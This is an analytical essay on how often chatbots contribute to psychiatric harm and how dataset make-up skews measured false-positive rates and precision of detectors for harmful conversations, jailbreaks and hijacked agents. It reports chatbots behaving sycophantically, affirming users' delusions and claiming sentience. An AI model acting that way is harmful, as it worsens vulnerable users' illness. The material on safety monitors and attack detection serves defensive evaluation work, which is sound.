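Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the 28 cases came from 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The rate is therefore 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700. With so few cases, chance alone could put the rate anywhere between about 0.009% and 0.019%.

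Most of those 215,712 patients presumably didn't have psychosis, and many may never have used a chatbot. If 5% had psychosis, the rate among those with psychosis would be 0.26%, 20 times as high. A rate among chatbot users would be at least as useful, but calculating it requires knowing how many patients use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, but notes that there are few figures for clinical populations.

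The raters also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases. It was an amplifier in 18, reinforcing distorted ideas in someone who already had symptoms, and the object of the delusion in six. It was a co-author in one, developing a harmful story with the patient over repeated exchanges. It was a catalyst in only three, bringing on symptoms in someone previously healthy. If "AI psychosis" means psychosis that a chatbot started, the rate is therefore about one in 72,000. Cumulative harm also includes amplification, so the higher rate is more appropriate here.

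Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases (17 of 28) involved a first psychotic episode, compared with 18% among patients with harmless chatbot use and 29% among those with delusions about AI only. This fits the large number of amplifier cases, because a first episode can build up over months. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in this early phase are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

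The 61% is not a first-episode patient's risk, because calculating that would require the number of first-episode patients at Vanderbilt who used chatbots and got no worse. Clinicians may also take a fuller history from someone they have never seen before, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use. The comparison groups, of 17 and 28 people, are too small to fully address this problem.

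### What clinicians don't write down

A study like this counts a case only if the patient or a relative mentions the chatbot, the clinician records it, and the note contains one of the search terms. Patients often don't mention it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND survey in which 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. The true Vanderbilt rate would be about 0.04% if clinicians recorded one case in three, and 0.13% if they recorded one in ten.

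*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it. A clinician who hears only "I use ChatGPT a lot" can't tell whether the chatbot is amplifying the patient's delusions or just providing recipes. Some of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use may be missed cases of this sort. If all 28 were, the count would double.

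Recording also changes over time. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with that model's well-documented sycophancy. The 23 months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess is probably not due to chance, but we can't attribute all of it to one model. Many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians who had read about AI psychosis may have begun to ask about it.

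Clinicians can also record a link between chatbot use and illness where none exists. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* quotes a researcher, Sarma, who calls this a "chicken and egg" problem because some patients with psychosis use chatbots heavily, but clinicians don't know how the two are connected. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose psychosis involved drugs, mania and a chatbot, and whose doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause. Three raters working from short notes would struggle to classify such a case reliably, and nobody has clinically validated the Vanderbilt rating system.

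### The Danish search

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of the public psychiatric service for the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million people. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that they had more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with twenty misspellings. Moore and colleagues, who cite the study, report that it found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

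That is 0.07% of patients, or about one in 1,400, more than five times the Vanderbilt rate. The difference doesn't show that Danish patients are at greater risk, because the Danish count covers any harm to mental health and the Vanderbilt count covers only psychosis. The Danish patients were probably also sicker on average, since they were treated by a regional psychiatric service, while the Vanderbilt rate is based on everyone receiving mental health care at the medical centre. Like the Vanderbilt search, the Danish one misses cases that clinicians didn't record, and it would also have missed notes in which the clinician wrote only "AI".

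The service covers a whole region of 1.4 million people, so the 38 people counted are about one in 37,000 of the general population over nearly three years. This is close to a minimum for recorded cases, since it leaves out everyone who was harmed but never reached the psychiatric service.

### Surveys

Surveys reach people who never see a psychiatrist, but most ask about use rather than harm. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. These ratings are not evidence that the advice was safe, since many of the Claude users with distorted beliefs were also pleased with their conversations.

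An earlier RAND survey had found 13.1%, according to HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens young adults use generative AI* (2025). The increase is too large to be chance. But in the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought advice monthly, or 8.6% of all young people, and in the later one, 42.8% of users did so at least monthly, or 8.2% of all young people. Regular use therefore hardly changed, and the whole increase came from occasional users. Some of it may also reflect wording, because the earlier survey asked about advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous.

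Surveys of older groups report higher figures. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) describes a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34.1% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, 27% in the past month and 3.6% daily. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 and found that 35.3% used a chatbot for this purpose at least once in a typical week. The share of heavy users is more relevant to cumulative harm. In Ueda's survey, 5.5% of respondents were heavy users, who discussed their mental health with a chatbot for long periods on several days a week. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other factors. But the respondents came from a commercial online panel, which may attract people who spend more time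 with chatbots than most.

A survey could also ask people directly whether a chatbot has made them lose touch with reality, but false positives affect surveys just as they affect detectors. If the true rate were one in 7,700, as among the Vanderbilt patients, a survey the size of Ueda's would include a true case less than a quarter of the time. It would also include careless respondents, since 15 of Ueda's 1,805 either finished in under a minute or gave the same answer to every item on a long scale. If just one of them ticked "yes" to a question about psychosis, the survey would put the rate at 0.055%, four times the true rate. The survey could also miss true cases, because people in the middle of a delusion would mostly answer "no".

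Asking respondents about friends and relatives as well would cover many more people. However, respondents know less about a friend's state of mind than their own, several may report the same person, and they are much more likely to notice a dramatic breakdown than a quiet one.

### Which rates can be compared

The table puts the main rates from outside the companies beside one each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

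| Rate | Share of | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | ChatGPT users | One week, 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI |
| 0.076% | Claude conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Severe potential for reality distortion | Sharma and colleagues |
| 0.21% | Public ChatGPT conversations | Whole sample | A real person seeking psychological help | epocrates |
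| 4.90% | Public ChatGPT conversations | Whole sample | Any mental health content | epocrates |
| 0.013% | Mental health patients, Vanderbilt | December 2022 – April 2026 | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened, as recorded in notes | Psychiatric News |
| 0.07% | Psychiatric patients, Central Denmark | September 2022 – June 2025 | Possible harm from a chatbot, as recorded in notes | PsyPost, Moore and colleagues |
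| 13.1% | Americans aged 12–21 | Any use, published November 2025 | Asking a chatbot for mental health advice | HealthDay |
| 19.2% | Americans aged 12–21 | Any use, asked in November 2025 | Asking a chatbot for mental health advice | McBain and colleagues |
| 27% | Americans aged 18–24 | Past month | Using a chatbot for mental health support | PhillyVoice |
| 35.3% | American online panel, aged 18–49 | Typical week | Using a chatbot for mental health support | Ueda |

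The two WildChat rates can be compared directly, and they differ only because their definitions differ. The two RAND surveys can be compared with some care about wording. The Vanderbilt and Danish rates can reasonably be compared because both describe patients over about three years, but one counts psychosis and the other counts any harm.

Most other pairs of figures are not comparable, including those among the three rates near 0.07%. If a quarter of the 1.4 million people in the Central Denmark Region used ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI's rate held there, about 245 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. The Danish notes contain 38 cases of possible harm in nearly three years. This gap is probably mostly because OpenAI counts distress from any cause and includes false flags, while the Danish researchers could count only people in psychiatric care whose clinicians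 had mentioned a chatbot.

The surveys count people, while the WildChat rates count conversations, so a third of adults discussing their mental health with a chatbot every week does not necessarily contradict a rate of 0.21% of conversations. If 100 people have 20 conversations each in a week, and 35 of those people have one about their mental health, then 1.75% of the conversations are about mental health, which falls between the two WildChat figures.

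To estimate a detector's precision in real traffic, an operator needs a prevalence counted in the same unit that the detector flags. The Claude rate would be roughly suitable for a detector that flags whole conversations, but the table has no suitable rate for one that flags users.

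## How the make-up of a labelled dataset changes the false-positive rate

Textbooks on medical testing usually teach that prevalence affects precision but not recall or the false-positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags 5 of the 100 harmless conversations in a test, it will still flag those 5 after the tester removes most of the harmful ones.

Like the earlier precision calculations, this holds only if the mix of harmful and harmless cases is all that changes. Building a dataset usually also changes which harmful and harmless cases are included and how they are labelled, because the builder picks the cases and pays someone to judge them.

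### An average over different kinds of conversation

A detector's overall false-positive rate is an average of its rates on different kinds of harmless conversation, weighted by how common each kind is.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of long emotional chats and 0.02% of everything else, and that long emotional chats make up 3% of harmless traffic. The error rates are invented, but the 3% is close to the 2.9% of Claude conversations that Anthropic classed as emotional. The overall rate is then:

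0.03 × 5% + 0.97 × 0.02% = 0.17%

The next table shows what three testers would conclude about this detector, assuming a recall of 90% and a prevalence of 0.15%.

| Harmless conversations in the test | False-positive rate | Precision it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Long emotional chats only | 5% | 2.6% |
| Random benign traffic | 0.17% | 44% |
| Everyday chats only | 0.02% | 87% |

The first tester would probably reject a usable detector. The third would expect about one flag in eight to be wrong, but after launch would find that more than half were wrong.

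Almost nine in ten of the false flags come from the 3% of chats that are long and emotional, so the overall false-positive rate depends heavily on who uses the service. On a companion app where such chats made up 60% of harmless traffic, the same detector would have a false-positive rate of 3% and, at the same prevalence, a precision of about 4%.

### Matched controls and easy ones

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) generated 600 conversations in which each message seems acceptable but the whole adds up to something forbidden, such as dangerous instructions given out in fragments. They also generated 600 harmless "twins" on the same topics. All the generated conversations had eight user messages. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in a validation set, then counted false alarms on 120 twins and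 on ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

| Detector | False alarms on matched twins | False alarms on ShareGPT chats |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three warning signs | 72.5% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 42.5% | 20% |
| Same network, trained to ignore the type of attack | 17.5% | 0% |

All three detectors did much worse on the twins. Part of the gap is artificial, because the researchers had removed ShareGPT chats that contained unsafe keywords, and those chats would probably have caused the most false alarms. Still, the 17.5% is a very poor estimate of the last detector's error rate in ordinary use.

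But matched controls don't always give the higher false-positive rate. When Mishra and colleagues added two more types of attack and retrained the networks, the new versions flagged 80% and 100% of the ShareGPT chats at thresholds chosen the same way as before. The networks had trained only on synthetic conversations, so their training did not determine how they would score ordinary ones, which happened to score close to the threshold. Raising one network's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut its false-positive rate on ShareGPT from 100% to zero. Testing on matched controls alone would not have revealed this problem.

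Easy negatives cause the opposite error. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector for attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. They first used 183 harmless conversations that a language model had written about subjects like cooking, travel and hobbies, and one threshold flagged 8.7% of them. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

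Some of that jump comes from length, because the detector scores a conversation by its most suspicious stretch, and a longer conversation has more chances to set it off. The synthetic conversations mostly had two turns, while the researchers chose real ones that matched the attacks in length. The real sample also contained some actual attacks, which counted as harmless. The 90.9% therefore isn't an estimate for random traffic, which would include many one-message conversations. But it does show that a low false-positive rate on polished synthetic conversations is weak evidence of a low rate on real ones.

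Even if matched controls give the wrong false-positive rate, a dataset still needs them to catch detectors that rely on shortcuts such as length. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme example of such a shortcut in CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 conversations. Every conversation in its positive class has three user messages and every one in its negative class has one, so a program that only counts user messages can classify them all correctly.

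Testing on random traffic would quickly expose a detector that flagged everyone who wrote three messages, but it is much worse at exposing a shortcut that affects few people. Suppose a detector flags every conversation about losing a relative to suicide, and no other harmless conversations. If these make up 0.05% of harmless conversations, its false-positive rate on random traffic is 0.05%, which looks excellent. A hundred matched controls about bereavement would reveal the fault immediately.

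Matching can also introduce a new shortcut. In one attack type in the twin experiment, a user gradually collects personal details about somebody. The harmful versions used fictional names, while the harmless twins asked about people like Marie Curie and Alan Turing. Name-recognition software picked up the famous names more readily, so the detector based on three warning signs tended to rate the harmless twins as riskier. In the first version of the dataset, its AUROC on these conversations was 0.16, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

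To estimate the false-positive rate in traffic, a builder also needs a large random sample of harmless conversations from that traffic. With the detector from the first table, 10,000 of these conversations would produce about 17 false flags. That would put the false-positive rate between roughly 0.10% and 0.27%, and precision between 33% and 58%.

Sampling each type of chat separately yields more information for the same effort. If the builder draws 1,000 harmless long emotional chats at random from traffic and the detector flags 50, its false-positive rate on such chats is between about 3.7% and 6.5%. These chats make up 3% of harmless traffic, so they add 0.11 to 0.20 percentage points to the overall rate. The builder still needs a separate sample of the other 97%, and a fairly accurate figure for the 3% share. Twins written for the purpose can't replace the 1,000 real chats, because no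 one knows what share of traffic they represent.

### Flagrant cases

Recall is also an average, so it depends on the mix of harmful cases. Suppose a detector catches 95% of flagrant cases, in which a chatbot openly confirms a delusion, and 40% of subtle ones. In a dataset where 90% of the harmful cases are flagrant, its recall is 89.5%. If only 20% of the harmful cases in real traffic are flagrant, its recall falls to 51%. At a false-positive rate of 0.17% and a prevalence of 0.15%, the lower recall reduces precision from 44% to 31%. A prevalence estimate that assumed the dataset's recall of 89.5% would be little more than half the true figure.

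Medical researchers have known about this problem since at least 1978, when David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, why so many promising tests had turned out to be useless in practice. One of their examples was a blood test for the protein carcinoembryonic antigen, which had at first seemed promising as a test for cancer. They argued that a test will look better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. It is easier to tell advanced cancer from good health than to tell early cancer from some other bowel complaint.

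*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer et al., 1999) measured the size of the effect across 218 evaluations of medical tests. It compared their diagnostic odds ratios, the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. Studies that recruited known patients and a separate healthy group reported ratios three times as high as studies of a single group of patients suspected of having the disease (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

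The detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a diagnostic odds ratio of 171. If that is three times the true ratio, the true ratio is 57. With recall still at 90%, the false-positive rate would then be 13.6%, and precision at a prevalence of 0.15% would fall from 2.6% to 1.0%. If the false-positive rate stayed at 5%, recall would be 75% and precision 2.2%. The bias in chatbot datasets may be larger or smaller than in medical studies, but most builders take harmful cases from one source and harmless ones from another, the practice Lijmer's group warned about.

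Choosing flagrant cases for the dataset can also hide a high false-positive rate. These cases get high scores, so a builder can set a high threshold, catch 90% of them and raise few false alarms. To catch 90% of subtle cases as well, the operator would have to lower the threshold, which would raise the false-positive rate.

The best example in this field is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users with delusions. The researchers built it from the 391,562 messages that people who reported harm had donated for the earlier study of delusional spirals. They split the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and looked for those with the highest concentration of a given behaviour, beginning with the top tenth. A language model then rated how clearly these windows showed the behaviour, and team members read the best candidates to confirm it.

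This table sets the share of chatbot messages with each behaviour in the full logs beside the share in the selected windows.

| Chatbot behaviour | Full logs | Selected windows |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 81.8% |
| Repeats back what the user said in summary | 36.3% | 75.2% |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 81.1% |
| Claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% | 30.3% |

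The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different language models for labelling. Even so, selection made these behaviours two to eight times as common in the sample as in the full logs, which already came from people who had suffered harm.

When GPT-4o wrote new replies to the same windows, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of them, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, where GPT-4o had also written most of the replies. The researchers had expected a drop because they had deliberately picked harmful conversations. They add that the original chats may have included context missing from the replay, such as ChatGPT's memory of other conversations.

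These choices suit a test of chatbots, which needs difficult material, but they would be a problem for anyone who reused the windows to measure a detector's recall. The selection also favoured windows that make sense without the earlier conversation. Cumulative harm often depends on that earlier conversation to make sense, so the selection tends to leave out the cases that are hardest to detect.

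Synthetic harmful cases can mislead in the same way. Mishra and colleagues trained their network on generated attacks and set its threshold to catch 90% of them. On 750 attacks written by people, the same threshold caught 20.7%. The network still ranked most of these attacks above ordinary chats (its AUROC was 0.919), so a new threshold would recover much of the loss, but developers would have to test on real cases to know they needed one.

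### Labelling when harm is rare

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose that a reviewer reads 100,000 random conversations, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. She recognises all 100 but also labels 1% of the harmless ones, or 999 conversations, as harmful. The rate of harm calculated from her labels is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 91% of the conversations she calls harmful are harmless. Measured against her labels, a perfect detector that flagged only the 100 real cases would have a recall of 9%.

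The same reviewer would do no damage on a balanced dataset. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, she would mislabel ten.

Labelling harmful conversations as harmless inflates the measured false-positive rate. If 1% of the conversations labelled harmless are really harmful, and the detector catches 90% of harmful conversations, then correct detections amounting to 0.9% of the set will be counted as false positives. A true false-positive rate of 0.1% would then look like 1.0%. This could easily happen with matched controls taken from distressed users. In random traffic, the rarity of harm limits the error. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a builder who assumed that every conversation was harmless would measure 0.23% instead of 0.1%.

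Rereading the flagged conversations fixes most of this second problem, but a reviewer who knows the detector flagged a conversation may be inclined to agree with the detector. Lijmer's group found that diagnostic odds ratios were about 1.3 times as high when the person making the final diagnosis knew the test result, though the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 1.9. Mixing in unflagged conversations, without telling the reviewer which are which, would remove that influence.

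People can also start to apply a label more broadly when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rarer. Warning people about the change in frequency didn't prevent the shift in their judgements, and neither did paying them to stay consistent.

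A moderator who reads mostly harmless chats might similarly start to see dependence in ordinary affection for a chatbot. That would raise the measured prevalence. It would also make a detector look more precise, because she would uphold more of its false flags.

Studies of visual search suggest the opposite. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a fairly simple remedy, which is to let people correct their last answer. Many of the misses came from answering too fast, and people often corrected them when given the chance.

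The same reviewer could show both effects. Deciding whether a user's attachment to a chatbot is unhealthy is like judging the dots, because the category has no sharp edge. Finding the one message in 400 that mentions a suicide plan is like searching the baggage. A reviewer could therefore start to flag more borderline attachment and also become more likely to miss the plan. No experiment seems to have measured either effect on people reading long chatbot conversations, so it's hard to say which would matter more. A team could test its own reviewers by mixing in conversations with known labels at regular intervals and checking whether the reviewers' answers drift.

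### AI judges

Language models now do much of this labelling. A model that judges each conversation in a fresh prompt has no record of the previous ones, so the rarity of harm can influence its judgements only if the prompt states the rate or includes several cases.

*Represented but misread* (2026) covers the first situation, in which a model is told how common one kind of text is. An ideal judge would shift its odds by the full correction for prevalence. Models that had not been trained as assistants shifted in the right direction, but by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. Suppose a judge gives a conversation a 90% chance of being harmful when told that half of all conversations are. If it is told instead that the rate is 1%, its answer should fall to 8%. With 6% of the ideal shift, the answer would be 87%, and with 51% it would be 46%. Training as assistants made most models, but not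 all, give the stated rate more weight. Telling a judge that harm is rare is therefore a poor substitute for correcting its scores afterwards.

Putting many items in one prompt is cheaper but makes the labels less stable. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models label social-media comments for harm and grade short answers, 25 items at a time. When they regrouped the same items at random, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed. For four larger models, 6% to 15% changed. This hardly showed up in accuracy measures, as AUROC stayed within about three points of its value when the model judged each item alone. The changes must largely have cancelled out in the aggregate, but individual conversations can still be mislabelled.

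Random groups all have roughly the same share of harmful items, so this experiment doesn't test rarity. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, comes closer to testing it. He showed twelve models a run of 5 to 50 earlier items, in which 90% of the verdicts were the same (either "yes" or "no"), and then a new item. The earlier verdicts shifted the verdict on the new item by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty.

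Temkit reports that the models favoured whichever answer had been most common, which would be the reverse of what Levari's group found in people. If so, the judge would miss more harmful conversations in a run of mostly harmless ones. However, the direction is uncertain, because his formula gives a positive score for moving towards the majority and his average score is negative. For content moderation, the confidence interval just touches zero. A five-point shift would matter a great deal when the true rate of harm is 0.15%, although most of the shift occurs on ambiguous items.

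Both papers recommend judging items separately where possible, at least the ambiguous ones. For long conversations this takes few extra prompts, since each conversation already fills most of one.

### What the existing datasets contain

Most labelled sets of long harmful conversations deal with people trying to misuse a chatbot. *TRACE* (2026) has 4,000 such conversations, spanning 300 harmful requests. Its harmless conversations include 2,400 on non-sensitive topics and others that lead step by step to one of 600 questions that sound dangerous but aren't. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses 98,626 conversations, and its harmless half includes "hard negatives" that share features with attacks, such as length, politeness and growing complexity.

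The table shows the make-up of these sets and the others discussed above. The share for *TRACE* assumes one conversation for each of the 600 questions.

| Dataset | Harmful material | Harmless controls | Dataset harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, synthetic | 600 generated attacks | 600 twins matched for topic and length | 50% |
| Mishra and colleagues, human-written | 750 attacks | 222 ShareGPT chats of the same length | 77% |
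| *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* | 48,339 attacks | 50,287 real chats and hard negatives | 49% |
| *TRACE* | 4,000 attacks | 2,400 ordinary chats, about 600 sensitive ones | 57% |
| Sheta and colleagues | 537 human-written attacks | 2,000 WildChat chats of similar length | 21% |
| Salmani and Lewis | 15,000 simulated conversations of 101 turns | None | Not applicable |
| *DelusionEval* | 677 windows from 18 people's logs | None | Not applicable |

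In the labelled datasets that have controls, harm is about 140 to 510 times as common as OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning. None of these datasets includes a random sample of traffic, so they can't be used to measure the false-positive rate in real use.

The datasets are also less varied than their sizes suggest. All 15,000 long conversations from Salmani and Lewis came from two opening requests, and a single automatic classifier labelled the replies. The synthetic set from Mishra and colleagues started from 75 fixed pieces of text. When they had a language model reword these, their network's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, which suggests the network had partly memorised the wording.

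Misuse is also a different problem from cumulative harm. In the set of 98,626 conversations, a conversation counts as harmful if any chatbot reply contains harmful content, so a filter that reads single replies could in principle find every case. A detector that does well on this set might find nothing to flag in the case of the woman and her noise diary.

*DelusionEval* is the only set in the table about psychological harm, but it can't be used to measure false positives because it has no conversations from similar people who came to no harm. In 60 of its 677 windows, the researchers were looking for good behaviour, namely a chatbot discouraging violence or self-harm, but these windows also come from people who reported harm. The set includes repeats, and only 589 of the windows are different. One participant supplied 99 windows and another supplied three.

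Other sources don't fill that gap. *DelusionEval* lists eleven comparable tests, and the five that focus on delusions all use simulated conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses 390,447 real messages, but they come from 19 people recruited largely through the same support group, and probably from the same logs. To measure the false-positive rate of delusion detectors, researchers would also need donated logs from heavy chatbot users who are well, and a large random sample of everyone else's.

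## Experiments that score detectors at realistic harm rates

A few studies now use the precision formula to score detectors at harm rates lower than those in their test sets.

*PreAct-Bench*, which tests whether models can foresee that an agent's plan will end in an unethical act, recalculates precision for one harm rate, 8%. The table's precision on balanced data is back-calculated from the published figures.

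| Model | Unethical plans missed | Precision, half of plans unethical | Precision, 8% unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 32% | 90% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 99% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 99% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma had the best F1 on balanced data of any model except GPT-5-mini, which had written the plans. Qwen3-8B is more typical. Gemma and Qwen3-8B both look precise on balanced data, but at a harm rate of 8%, most of their flags would be wrong. Gemma's F1 is also much higher than gpt-oss's on balanced data, but at 8% it is slightly lower (0.50 compared with 0.53).

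GPT-5.4 had perfect precision because it flagged none of the harmless plans, but there were at most 1,000 of them, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. At a prevalence of 0.15%, that rate would lower its precision to 26%.

False alarms can also cluster in one subject. GPT-4o flagged about 6% of the harmless plans in politics, but none in academia, law, cybersecurity or daily life. At a harm rate of 8%, only 37% of its flags on political plans would be right.

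*PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% rate. No model met both criteria. Qwen3-30B came closest, but when it reasoned before answering, its miss rate rose to 52% with almost the same precision. GPT-5-mini sorted the Qwen models' missed cases by cause. In most of them, the model either accepted a plan because it followed formal procedures, or judged each step separately and overlooked where the plan was leading.

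*PreAct-Bench* resembles cumulative harm in one respect, because a detector that judged each step separately would also miss the case of the woman with the noise diary. Otherwise it differs greatly from a chatbot conversation. The plans have only 5 to 10 steps, a language model wrote them all, and they contain no user whose state of mind could change. Even so, early warning was very hard. When Gemma saw only the first 40% of the steps leading up to the unethical act, its average F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.26. Unless its flags were right less often than random guesses, it caught fewer than one in five unethical plans at that stage.

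### Hijacked agents at four attack rates

Abbasi and colleagues evaluated detectors of hijacked AI agents at attack rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The main test used 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions, all synthetic, and 225 of the harmless ones were deliberately difficult. For the detectors they trained, they set the threshold in advance to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck, the released monitor, used its own rule. The precision figures below are calculated from each detector's recall and false-positive rate.

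| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% | At 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour statistics, such as session length | 80% | 28% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 13% | 24% |
| Behaviour statistics plus tool counts | 77% | 19% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 17% | 31% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 13% | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| AlignmentCheck with an open model | 85% | 22% | 3.7% | 7.3% | 17% | 30% |

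The four detectors rank in the same order of precision at every harm rate, with the neural network first. Any detectors with fixed thresholds would keep their order, because changing the harm rate multiplies the odds that a flag is right by the same factor for each of them.

Each row describes only one threshold, though, and an operator might prefer another. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also report prevalence-weighted average precision, which covers all thresholds. To calculate it, they lower the threshold step by step. At each step they work out what the precision would be at the chosen attack rate, and multiply it by the recall gained since the last step. The score is the sum of these products:

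weighted average precision = sum of (recall gained at each threshold × precision there at the chosen prevalence)

A hypothetical detector has three possible thresholds. The strictest catches 40% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. The middle one catches 80% and flags 2%, and the loosest catches all attacks and flags 50%. At a 2% attack rate, the precisions are 89%, 45% and 4%, and the gains in recall are 40, 40 and 20 percentage points. The score weights each precision by its gain in recall, which gives 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.04, or about 0.54. The same detector would score 0.92 on balanced data and 0.17 at an attack rate of 0.15%. A detector that scores sessions at random gets a score roughly equal to the attack rate.

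The next table sets this measure beside AUROC, which ignores prevalence.

| Detector | AUROC | Weighted average precision at 1% | At 2% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from the full text | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 |
| Behaviour statistics plus tool counts | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 |
| AlignmentCheck, open model | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 |
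| Behaviour statistics | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.287 |

The ranking by weighted average precision is the same at all three rates, but it differs from the ranking by AUROC. AlignmentCheck with the open model has a higher AUROC than the behaviour statistics, but only about half their weighted average precision at the 1% rate. When attacks are rare, a few harmless sessions with very high scores greatly reduce average precision but barely change AUROC.

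The near-perfect detector in the top row had mostly learned artifacts of how the data were made, a flaw that correcting for prevalence does not fix. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions used for training and in 5% of the hijacked ones. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, the detector's AUROC was 0.52, about as good as guessing.

Even without such a flaw, the corrected figure can vary greatly between test sets. AlignmentCheck running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless synthetic sessions but only 3.8% of the harmless recorded ones. Its precision at a 2% attack rate was therefore 5.4% on the synthetic benchmark and 32% on the recorded one. An operator who saw only the better result would expect about two false alarms for each attack caught, but could get 17.

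In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues made attacks rare by discarding most of the hijacked sessions. With 825 harmless sessions, a 2% attack rate left only 17 hijacked ones. For the detector that combined behaviour statistics with tool counts, discarding sessions made the confidence interval about two and a half times as wide as it was when they kept every session and reweighted the results.

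These experiments differ from long chatbot conversations because the detectors read records of tool calls from finished sessions, and the harm comes from an outside attacker. The attack rates of 1% to 10% are also higher than most of the estimates for distress or distorted beliefs. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the neural network's precision would be about 2%.

### Training on unbalanced data

Experiments can also vary the share of harm in the training data. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety filter, to recognise unsafe prompts written in Taiwan. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, 7.2% of them unsafe, and another on 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe. They tested both on the same 665 prompts, a fifth of them unsafe. The bottom two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

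| | Trained on 7.2% unsafe | Trained on 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Precision on the test set | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Precision at 7.2% prevalence | 97% | 89% |
| Precision at 0.15% prevalence | 43% | 13% |

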